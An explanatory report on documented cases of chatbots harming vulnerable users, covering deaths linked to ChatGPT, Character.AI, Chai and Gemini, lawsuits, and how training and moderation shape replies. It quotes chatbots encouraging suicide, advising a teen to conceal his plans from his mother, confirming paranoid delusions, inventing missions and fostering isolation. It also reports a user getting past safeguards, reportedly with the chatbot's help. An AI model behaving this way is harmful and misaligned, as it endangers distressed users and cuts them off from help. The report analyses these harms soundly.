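# Harmful conversations between AI chatbots and vulnerable users: the documented cases and the role of training and moderation

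## How chatbots are trained and moderated, and what counts as a documented case

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the most widely used one in the United States, in November 2022. By February 2026, about half of US adults used a chatbot and roughly a quarter used one daily, according to a survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). Most use chatbots to look things up or get work done, but some also write about loneliness, fear or the wish to die. Since 2023, court filings, news investigations, psychiatric records and leaked conversation logs have described chatbots that encouraged suicide, confirmed delusions, pursued sexual talk with minors or gave dangerous advice to people in distress.

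People still disagree about how common such conversations are and how far the companies' training and moderation contributed to them. Understanding the disagreement requires some knowledge of how a chatbot produces a reply and what each kind of record can establish.

### From training text to reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, the function assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

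Developers first set a model's numerical parameters by pretraining. They run the model over a very large amount of text (web pages, books, forum posts, computer code) and adjust it to give a higher probability to the word that came next. The resulting model has no consistent manner and can continue almost any kind of writing, including crisis-line guidance, love letters, conspiracy forum posts and fiction about machines becoming conscious. If someone in despair writes to a model at this stage, its continuation may be kind, cruel or equally despairing.

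Fine-tuning is further training that makes a model behave in a chosen way. Developers train it on example conversations that show the tone and limits they want. They also have raters choose the better of two replies the model generates to the same message. They use many such comparisons to build a second model that predicts which replies people will prefer. This second model's score is the reward signal, and developers train the chatbot further to raise it. Raters typically see a short exchange, so developers learn little from their choices about how the same style of answer affects someone who has been writing for six hours. Reward signals can also favour flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025.

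The company that runs the product then places a system prompt before every conversation. This is a block of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that sets rules, tone and sometimes a persona, which is a character with a name, a history and a temperament. On some services, other users write the personas.

The model stores nothing between replies. At each turn, the software gives it the system prompt and the conversation so far, up to a maximum length known as the context window. What the user and chatbot have already written therefore shapes the next reply. If forty earlier messages treat a neighbour as a spy, the next one probably will too, unless fine-tuning has strongly trained the model against it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which ten rounds of discussion substantially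 changed how models responded to questions such as a moral dilemma. Real conversations can run to hundreds of rounds. Many products also store notes about the user and insert them into later conversations, so a new chat starts with some of the contents of the old one.

Moderation works on the conversation from outside the model. Programs called classifiers label messages that show, for example, a risk of self-harm. Depending on its rules, the system may then display a crisis line, block the reply or escalate the conversation by passing it to a human reviewer, a relative, an emergency service or the police. Moore and colleagues recount that in August 2025 OpenAI described changes to ChatGPT that included referrals to crisis lines and human review of conversations that indicated a risk of physical harm.

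A chatbot may produce a harmful sentence because its pretraining data contained similar text, because fine-tuning rewarded such replies, because the sentence fit an assigned persona, or because a long conversation made it likely. A classifier may also have failed to catch it. The user's copy of the conversation rarely shows which of these happened.

### Assistants, companions and the people who confide in them

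A general assistant is a chatbot sold for any task, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is for friendship, romance or role-play. The advocacy group Common Sense Media describes AI companions as "digital friends" that users can customise with traits and personalities, according to CBS News.

The distinction between general assistants and companion chatbots describes what a company sells, and users often ignore it. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) examined 71 news articles about psychiatric crises after chatbot use. ChatGPT, a general assistant, was the product in 51 of them. Across all 71 articles, 39 portrayed the chatbot as a companion or friend and another 12 as a romantic or sexual partner, so at least 31 of the ChatGPT articles must have portrayed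 it in one of those roles.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots this way vary widely with the wording of the question. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that in the February 2026 survey, 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, also from Pew, breaks the first figure down by age, with 20% of those under 30 and 2% of those 65 and over. Three months later, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) put the share of adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes at 27%. That category was much broader and, according to Newsday, included entertainment and relationship advice as well as romantic chat and connection when alone.

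Estimates for teenagers vary even more widely. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reports that 16% of Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed in autumn 2025 used chatbots for casual conversation. In the same survey, 12% used them for emotional support or advice, according to Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds used them for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. That is a broad measure, since these feelings are common in adolescence. In England, only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students said they used chatbots for mental health support, and nearly all of those also had help from friends, family or services, according to Dolan's *Few teens use AI chatbots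 for mental health support* (2026). A Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

The surveys agree more closely on who confides in chatbots. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 37% of US children aged 9 to 17 who use AI have discussed feelings or personal problems with it. The share was 45% among those who often or sometimes felt lonely and 31% among the rest. Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that nearly a third of adult users of generative AI have turned to it for help with their mental health, as have almost half of the users in severe psychological distress. The people who bring their troubles to a chatbot are therefore, on average, more fragile than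 chatbot users as a whole. This doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely or ill, since lonely people may simply be looking for company.

### Vulnerable users, sycophancy and delusion

A vulnerable user is someone more easily harmed by a conversation because of age, mental illness, cognitive decline, isolation or acute distress. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco, gives an example in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* A colleague's patient, who worries a great deal about her health, tells ChatGPT about an ache. It replies that the ache sounds fairly normal and lists more serious signs that would warrant a call to a doctor. That is a good answer for most people, but this patient sends the same question 20 times a day, and the repeated reassurance may feed her anxiety. A doctor or a friend would notice the repetition by the third time.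 A classifier that scores one message at a time would miss it, because each message is harmless on its own.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or of the user's interest. It makes users' ratings of a chatbot's advice hard to interpret. In RAND's survey, 92% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot called the advice somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that this may reflect flattery more than the quality of the advice.

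Agreement is especially risky when the user's belief is a delusion. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which Moore and colleagues quote, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence." They may be persecutory (others are plotting against me), grandiose (I have a unique power or mission) or erotomanic (a particular person is in love with me). Psychosis is the broader clinical state in which delusions occur with hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and trouble functioning in daily life. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which user and chatbot each reinforce the false beliefs the other expresses. Delusions about machines are much older than chatbots. A classic 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them.

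"AI psychosis" is a press term, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. Specialists object to both words. Moore and colleagues write "AI delusions" instead, because a delusion is a symptom that a reader can look for in a conversation, whereas psychosis is a clinical condition that requires a diagnosis. Sarma objects to "AI" because it implies that the chatbot was the cause, and prefers "AI-associated psychosis", according to UCSF Magazine. Heavy chatbot use could be an early symptom, like the many showers that one of Sarma's patients, who has bipolar disorder, takes when a manic episode begins. Or the chatbot could bring forward or worsen an episode that was coming anyway. Sarma thinks it unlikely that a chatbot would trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but adds that nobody knows for sure.

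### What each kind of record can show

A case is better documented when people outside the conversation can check more of it. A full transcript is the best evidence of what the chatbot wrote. It shows who first raised an idea, how the other side responded, and how often the chatbot pointed to outside help. Moore and colleagues obtained such transcripts from 19 users, with 391,562 messages in all. These were too many to read closely, so the researchers had a language model label them and checked a sample by hand. (A language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria is called a model judge.) Even a full transcript omits the system prompt, the classifier scores and what was happening in the rest of the user's life. Transcripts also come only from people who chose to share them.

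An excerpt in a complaint is weaker evidence than a full transcript. A complaint is the document that opens a lawsuit, and it states the plaintiff's allegations before any court has tested them. The quoted lines may be genuine, but the plaintiff's lawyers selected them and may have left out dozens of messages in between that urged the user to seek help. The company may quote those messages in its reply, but its excerpts are selected too.

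Relatives can describe how the person slept, worked and behaved before and after the conversations began, which no chat log contains. They are poor witnesses to the conversations themselves, because most users keep these private. In RAND's survey, 63% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. Families may have learned much of what they know afterwards, from a phone or laptop.

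A clinical note records a trained observer's account of a patient's diagnosis, medication and history, so it is better evidence than any chat log of whether an illness began before the chatbot use. But its information about the chatbot is often limited to what the patient mentioned. Moore and colleagues point out that two earlier studies of chatbots and delusions, a report on a single patient and a search through psychiatrists' notes, did not analyse transcripts. Sarma's group at UCSF is trying to combine the two kinds of record by asking psychiatric patients for their chat logs and comparing these with what clinicians know about the patients.

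Entries in incident databases rank last because they mostly summarise other records. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, relies largely on press reports, and nearly every line includes "allegedly" or "reportedly". Its entries are useful for finding cases but not for counting them, because their scope varies so much. On its page *Vulnerable chatbot users*, one entry concerns the death of a 16-year-old, another covers at least 10,000 role-play bots, and a third covers OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of a mental health crisis or emotional dependence. The categories can also be wrong. For example, a 23-year-old man who died is listed as both a person harmed and a "deployer" of the system.

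### How the known cases reached the public

Most of the well-known cases became public through journalism, and much of that journalism followed lawsuits. Chung and colleagues searched Google News for coverage from November 2022 onward, screened 214 articles and kept 71, which described 36 separate cases. But all 71 articles date from between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. During that period, in November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI. The review therefore covers one wave of reporting, in English and French, and provides little information about earlier years.

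Of the 45 articles for which the coders recorded anything about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Chung and colleagues suggest that one reason is that lawsuits give journalists a ready narrative, named parties, and documents such as complaints and transcripts. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles with a coded evidence type, but many of these may be excerpts a plaintiff chose. Family testimony was the next most common type, with eight articles, and one article relied on a police or medical document.

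The omissions matter more for judging cause. In 38 of the 71 articles, the person's psychiatric history was missing or unclear, and only four articles explicitly raised an alternative explanation for what happened. About half of the coded articles didn't indicate how long or how intensively the person had used the chatbot. Reporters were fairly careful with their verbs. Of 61 articles, 33 used "alleged" and five used "caused", though none of those five relied mainly on a police or medical document.

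The review's totals describe what the press reported and do not estimate how dangerous chatbots are. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, and 19 of the 21 articles about minors concerned a death. These are counts of articles, so a death that five newspapers covered counts five times. Deaths are also far more likely to lead to lawsuits and headlines than a bad month or a brief hospital stay, and the review's percentages are not based on the total number of users.

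## Suicides and self-harm after conversations with chatbots

Six deaths between 2023 and 2026 have left enough of a public record to compare. Three of the people had used companion apps and three had used ChatGPT. Most of the information comes from relatives and their lawyers, and the companies have answered in very different degrees of detail. (In the United States, anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 at any hour.)

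### Three deaths after the use of companion apps

In March 2023, a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a persona on the companion app Chai. His widow said he had become extremely anxious about climate change and found an outlet in the chatbot. According to her account and the chat logs she shared with the press, he came to believe that he could sacrifice his life and that AI would save the planet in return, and Eliza encouraged the idea. It wrote that they would live together in paradise, and at one point it asked, "If you wanted to die, why didn't you do it sooner?"

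The widow chose what to share, and her description of the man's anxiety is not a diagnosis, but there is a written record of the chatbot's messages. Chai's founder acknowledged the incident and said the company was working to make the model safer and had begun adding "helpful text" beneath messages on unsafe topics. Because Chai made this change in response to the death, the man probably never saw such text.

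That November, a 13-year-old girl in Colorado died by suicide after extensive use of Character.AI, whose personas are often modelled on fictional characters. She confided mainly in a persona based on Hero, from the video game *Omori*, telling it about suicidal thoughts and other mental health struggles. She also had sexually explicit exchanges with other personas, which the chatbots often started. Her messages to Hero show that she was in distress while she used the app, but not whether the distress or the heavy use came first.

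Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI. She alleges that he formed an intense attachment to a chatbot based on the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen and became increasingly isolated. In his last conversations, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot allegedly told him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love."

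That line does not itself mention death. A romantic character might write it to any absent lover, and a persona written for romance gives a language model little reason to break character. Garcia's case depends on the context. The boy had already told the persona he was thinking of suicide, and "home" may have meant dying to him. A human reader would probably have noticed that second meaning.

Character.AI argued in court that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers what a chatbot writes. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The company later settled, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). The family's account was not tested in court, because the free-speech argument didn't depend on whether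 the chatbot contributed to the death and the case settled before that question was decided.

### Adam Raine

The record is much fuller for Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his devices after his death and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August they filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), and their complaint quotes dozens of exchanges. The quotations are probably accurate, since OpenAI holds the originals and its published objection is that the parents quoted selectively.

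In September 2024 he began asking ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness, anxiety and the numbness he felt after his grandmother and dog died. At first ChatGPT replied mildly, explaining emotional numbness and asking what still mattered to him. He answered that he lived for his family. In December he wrote that he found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people take comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". A therapist might say something similar, but would then ask how close the patient was to acting on the thought.

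The parents also allege that, from January 2025, ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide methods. They describe four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April. He told ChatGPT about all of them and wrote that nobody else knew.

Some of the most troubling passages concern his family. When he said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything and was still there. In late March he tried to get his mother to notice an injury, and told ChatGPT that she had said nothing. It sympathised and added, "You're not invisible to me." Three days later ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" not to open up to her for now. He then wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, and wrote, "Let's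 make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

According to the complaint, in the last week the chatbot treated his plan as reasonable and even admirable. When he said that he didn't want his parents to blame themselves, it replied that this did not mean he owed them survival, and offered to help him write them a letter. The lawyers date this exchange to five days before his death in one place and one day before it in another, which the full logs should settle. In the final conversation, the chatbot told him that his wish to die did not come from weakness.

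The parents also quote or describe replies in which ChatGPT supported their son's hesitation or suggested that he get help. When he said that he had come close and stopped, it wrote that "that part of you that hesitates is worth listening to". When he sent a series of messages saying that he would act that night, it suggested in each reply that he reach out for help. It recommended medical attention after two of the attempts. The parents object that the conversation always continued afterwards.

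By March Adam was using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day, according to the complaint. The Washington Post put the figure at about five hours, based on logs from the family's lawyers, according to i24NEWS's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT played role in teen's suicide*. The parents also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because chatbots usually write far more than their users do, and a reply that names a suicide crisis line may add to the total. OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025).

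### OpenAI's defence and the family's reply

OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. Its lawyers wrote that a full reading of the chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Insurance Journal, 2025), and they gave several reasons.

Adam had told the chatbot that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts, among other risk factors, for several years before he used it. The family's own complaint supports this, quoting him as saying that he had been suicidal "since I was like 11", about five years before his death. OpenAI also says that he had a history of depression and was taking a medication that could make suicidal thoughts worse, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. If he started the medication or changed the dose that winter, it might explain part of the decline that his parents attribute to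 ChatGPT. Judging that would require the dates from his medical records.

OpenAI's lawyers also say that ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times", or about once every two days over roughly seven months of use. This rules out the possibility that ChatGPT only encouraged him. However, the total doesn't show when the referrals came or what followed them. A referral still counts if ChatGPT gave a crisis number and then went on discussing the plan, or if it undercut the referral a few days later by advising him not to talk to his mother.

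According to the same filing, Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to others, including people he trusted, and that they had ignored him. OpenAI offers this as evidence that the chatbot did not cut him off from other people. His parents quote his attempt to make his mother notice as evidence that he wanted someone to step in, and that ChatGPT used her silence to strengthen its own place in his life. The two readings are compatible, since he may have felt ignored and the chatbot may have made that feeling worse.

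OpenAI argues that he broke its rules. The rules barred him from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for suicide or self-harm, or bypassing its safety measures, according to Gizmodo. The company also says he got information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI service and a website.

The argument that he bypassed the safeguards is the strongest of these, because it concerns how the worst replies came about. If he misled the model, some of its answers were based on a misreading of his question. The parents reply in their complaint that ChatGPT itself showed him how to get around the safeguards, while acknowledging that he might be asking for personal reasons. The other two rules may affect legal responsibility, but they have little to do with cause, since a teenager in a suicidal crisis is unlikely to stop because of the terms of use. The other sources weaken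 the claim that he depended on ChatGPT for information, but they don't account for the passages about his mother and brother, which no website would have written to him.

Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" and objected in particular to the idea that Adam violated the terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Insurance Journal reports. In a longer statement quoted by Radio Royal, Edelson said the company had ignored the family's main evidence. He said OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market without full testing and had twice changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. He also said the company had no explanation for what ChatGPT wrote in the last hours of Adam's life.

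The chat transcripts could settle most of the dispute about what ChatGPT wrote and how often its responses changed after a referral, but not the claims about testing and the Model Spec, which concern decisions inside the company. OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal and said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted "selective portions" that needed more context. In December 2025 it added that the family wanted only part of them kept sealed and that it would follow the court's decision.

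### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had recently completed a master's degree at Texas A&M University, died by suicide in July 2025. His parents' lawsuit is one of seven that OpenAI faced that November. Four concern people who died by suicide, according to Fortune (2025). All seven allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

The parents' complaint includes a transcript of their son's final exchange with ChatGPT, which lasted hours. *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing the parents, says the chatbot repeatedly asked whether it was time yet and suggested that his childhood cat would be waiting for him after his death. Another line from the exchange reads "you're not rushing, you're just ready". The lawyers also allege that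 ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and isolated him from his family by writing messages designed to create an intense relationship of trust.

If the lawyers describe the transcript accurately, this is the clearest example among the six cases of a chatbot encouraging someone to die. ChatGPT allegedly raised the question of timing on its own initiative, repeatedly, on the last night, whereas in the Raine exchanges it mostly agreed with what Adam had already written.

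The months before that night are much harder to judge, because the lawyers' summary doesn't describe Shamblin's mental health before he used ChatGPT or how long he had used it. It also doesn't mention any referral to help, though a plaintiffs' summary would be unlikely to mention one.

OpenAI's public statements on the later suits have been less detailed than its defence in the Raine case. In November 2025 it said only that it was reviewing the new filings. After the court combined the California cases into a single proceeding, OpenAI promised to handle them with care, transparency and respect for the people involved.

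### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide on 22 April 2026. His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October, and their complaint was one of 13 that the company faced in two days, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) describe him as healthy, with no history of mental health issues, and say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

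Mathias had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His family alleges that after he brought up a book he was reading on Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and convinced him over about three months that life was suffering. His father, Charbel Habib, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (the Greek philosophers' term for a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias had written on the back of one of his paintings, "The flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN."

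In late March he began to express suicidal thoughts and asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert anyone, and it romanticised death with references to figures such as Seneca, a Stoic who died by suicide. On the day he died, he told it he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it complied. The Lebanese broadcaster LBCI's *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته* reports that the family also says ChatGPT knew he was a minor.

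Much depends on whether ChatGPT led him into these subjects "unprompted", as the lawyers claim. He was already reading about a Stoic, and almost any introduction to Stoicism covers suffering and the death of Seneca. The painting shows that he took the vocabulary seriously, but not that ChatGPT was the first to suggest that a flourishing mind must suffer. The same material is much harder to defend after late March, because by then he had asked whether he should kill himself. Only the full logs can show whether the model still had that question in its context window or its saved notes. The scheduling request is less ambiguous because, as the family describes it, the message itself mentioned his death.

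As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have replied publicly to the Habib allegations specifically. The San Francisco Focal reports that in the coordinated cases, which now number 33, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would exempt the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. Like Character.AI's free-speech argument, this defence could succeed regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

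### What the cases have in common

Secrecy needs the most careful interpretation. Raine's parents learned what he had been writing only after his death, and the Habib family waited three months for information from the investigators who had Mathias's devices. But most of the young people in RAND's survey who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot had also told nobody, and nearly all of them presumably came to no such harm. A chatbot that advises concealment would be unusual, and Raine's case is the only one of the six with direct quotations of a chatbot doing so. The Setzer and Shamblin families allege isolation more generally. Withdrawal from family is also a common sign of depression, so the illness, the chatbot or both could have caused it.

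In more of the cases, the chatbot spoke as if it had a special bond with the user. ChatGPT told Raine that it knew him better than his brother did. Eliza promised the Belgian man a shared paradise, and Setzer's persona called him "my love". Habib's family describes his chatbot as more a teacher than a friend, and in the quoted lines it never claims to understand him better than other people did.

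The chatbots explicitly encouraged the wish to die in the lines quoted from Eliza, from Raine's conversations and from Shamblin's last night. In the Setzer and Habib cases, whether the chatbot did so depends on how one reads an ambiguous sentence in context. The Colorado girl's case is more about what a child confided to software that could not act on it.

The cases differ in most other respects. The users ranged in age from 13 to their thirties. One had had suicidal thoughts since childhood, one was preoccupied with fear about the climate, and one had no known history. The Belgian man talked to Eliza for six weeks, while Raine used ChatGPT for about seven months. Only the Belgian man is reported to have held a belief that looks delusional. The allegations about sexual role-play concern Character.AI, and those about detailed practical information concern ChatGPT.

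Some of the similarity between the cases may come from the lawyers. Tech Justice Law took part in the first suits against Character.AI and in the Raine, Shamblin and Habib cases. An organisation that believes chatbots isolate people and foster dependence will look for passages that show it, and will choose clients whose logs contain them. But the Belgian case became public through a widow and the press, more than a year before the first of these lawsuits. It involved the same intimate bond and encouragement to die, with a different company's chatbot. So litigation alone doesn't explain the pattern, although one early case can't show how common it is.

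### What would have happened otherwise

A transcript can prove that a chatbot wrote something dangerous to a suicidal person, but it cannot prove that the person would have lived if the chatbot had written something else, or if there had been no chatbot. The exchanges quoted in the Raine case come close to proving that the chatbot wrote something dangerous.

ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide in any given month even if it had no effect on anyone. Many of them would have used it shortly before their deaths, and some would have told it how they felt. A death that follows a conversation can therefore be a coincidence, but coincidence doesn't explain what the chatbot said, such as when it asked a young man whether it was time yet. The known cases also overrepresent harm, because when a conversation helps someone through a bad night, the family has no reason to sue and reporters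 seldom hear of it. A collection of deaths therefore can't show whether chatbots save more people than they harm.

A person's earlier health doesn't establish whether a chatbot contributed to the harm. Raine's long history makes it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT, but it also makes him the kind of user a bad reply could hurt most. Habib's lack of a known history removes one other explanation, but teenagers often hide distress, and people with no diagnosis also die by suicide.

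Better replies from a chatbot might not be enough to prevent a suicide. A 29-year-old American woman died by suicide in February 2025 after months of talking to a ChatGPT persona called Harry, which she used as a therapist. It told her to seek more help, but it could not call anyone, and her parents found the conversations five months after her death.

A different reply seems most likely to have mattered when Raine wrote about leaving a sign in his room. He said he wanted someone to find it and stop him, and ChatGPT told him not to leave it out. If it had urged him to wake his parents, he might have done so. But three days earlier he had tried to show his mother an injury, and by his account she had not noticed.

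## Delusions, violence and users who believed the chatbot was real

The Belgian man who talked to Eliza wanted to die and believed that AI would save the planet in return for his death. Other users have acted on beliefs just as strange. One killed his mother, one went armed to a site near an airport to free a machine he thought of as his wife, and one left home to meet a woman who did not exist. The chatbots agreed that someone was plotting against the user, told him he had a mission or had made a great discovery, or claimed to be conscious or human. Several did more than one of these.

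*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) used 40 real reports of delusions that chatbots had reinforced to build simulated users for safety tests. The paper uses three themes: a sentient or godlike AI, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and spiritual or messianic revelation. It does not treat persecution as a separate theme, though persecution is central to the best-documented killing.

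### Confirming a persecution

In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had moved in with her in 2018, the year of his divorce. Police reports describing his alcohol problems, suicide threats and suicide attempts begin late that year, about four years before ChatGPT was released. His mother's estate later sued OpenAI, and the lawsuit also describes him as already mentally unstable when he encountered GPT-4o.

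Much of what ChatGPT wrote to him is public because he filmed it. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolls through his conversations. ChatGPT told him that he wasn't mentally ill, that people were conspiring against him and that he had been chosen for a divine purpose. It also put his risk of being deluded at "near zero".

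When his mother's blinking printer disturbed him, ChatGPT told him it was "not just a printer" but a surveillance device, according to the complaint quoted in Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*. When he said that his mother and a friend had tried to drug him through his car's vents, ChatGPT described this as part of a coordinated assassination attempt. In both exchanges, ChatGPT confirmed and expanded a suspicion he had raised. But when he asked it to look for hidden messages in a restaurant receipt, he suggested only that there was a message, and ChatGPT supplied the content, finding symbols that it linked to his mother and a demon.

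The estate's lawyers say ChatGPT gave a paranoid man a target. The full logs would show whether it pointed to his mother before he did. Even if he suspected her first, ChatGPT should not have agreed. Aquilina and colleagues summarise the psychiatric guidance as acknowledging what the person is going through without endorsing the belief, then steering them towards safety and professional help. ChatGPT could have written that it must be exhausting to feel watched at home, and asked whether he had talked to a doctor about it.

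The chats Soelberg made public contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT never suggested he see a mental health professional, but it also says in the lawsuit that OpenAI has declined to hand over the full chat history. That allegation can therefore be based only on the chats he chose to post, and he had little reason to film a reply that told him to get help. The unseen conversations could also be worse than the published ones.

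OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it would review the filings. Collins and colleagues report that the company described its work training ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people to real-world support, but did not address the merits of the allegations. The coordination order for the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the estate's suit alongside *Raine*.

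The public record of another killing contains much less about the chatbot. In February 2025, a man in Readfield, Maine, killed his wife. A state forensic psychologist testified that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed that his wife had become part machine. The testimony is good evidence of his state of mind, but it doesn't establish whether ChatGPT ever agreed with him.

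### Conferring a mission

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief business. He had no documented history of mental illness but was going through a divorce. Time reported that police had arrested him in January 2025 on a charge of domestic battery against his wife, to which he pleaded not guilty. His father's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said Gavalas went to Gemini, Google's general assistant, "for some comfort and to talk about video games" (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). Edelson also represents the Raine family and Adams's estate.

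After his son's death, Joel Gavalas found chat logs that filled 2,000 printed pages. The Wall Street Journal reviewed transcripts, and the Greek newspaper To Vima carries the Journal's account. At first Gemini offered the son sympathy about his marriage. They then discussed whether AI could be sentient, and he began using Gemini's voice mode, which responds to the emotion in a user's speech. "You're way too real," he told it. He named the chatbot Xia, and it came to call him its husband.

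According to the lawsuit, Gemini then said it needed a robotic body and devised missions to get one. It sent Gavalas to a storage facility near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. The suit alleges that the plan was to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy all records and witnesses. Gavalas told Gemini he had gone there armed with knives, but no truck came. On 1 October, Gemini sent him back to the facility for a medical mannequin and gave him a door code. When the code failed, Gemini said the mission had been compromised and told him to withdraw.

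Both trips tested the belief, and the prediction failed each time. Gavalas might then have given up the delusion if he had held it alone, although many delusions persist despite stronger evidence against them. But a language model continuing a spy story can easily explain a missing truck, since in such stories the enemy often gets there first. The model also helped sustain the belief by mixing fact with invention. Edelson argues that the addresses made the story more convincing because Gavalas could visit them and find real buildings.

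Gemini also suggested that federal agents were watching him and that he couldn't trust his father. The mission now involved persecution, and Gemini had cast doubt on someone well placed to notice that something was wrong. His father, Joel Gavalas, remembers him saying that Gemini had convinced him AI could be real, which seemed odd to Joel but not alarming. In late September, the son abruptly quit the business they had built together.

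Gavalas died by suicide on 2 October 2025. In the transcripts, Gemini told him they could be together only if he became a digital being. He repeatedly said he was afraid and worried about what his death would do to his family. Gemini agreed that the true explanation would be "a cruelty" to them, and suggested that he leave letters and videos saying he had found a new purpose. As in the Raine case, the user gave a reason to live and the chatbot responded by helping him write a farewell.

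Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. It adds that Google's models generally do well in such conversations but "are not perfect". The transcripts partly support this account. Gemini told Gavalas several times that it was a language model engaged in fictional role-play, and it sometimes tried to end the conversation. In the final conversation, it directed him to a suicide hotline a couple of times. But the story resumed after the reminders, which may also have meant little to him by then. He believed that the chatbot was his wife, a conscious being held captive in a warehouse, and he could have thought that her captors made her write that she was mere software.

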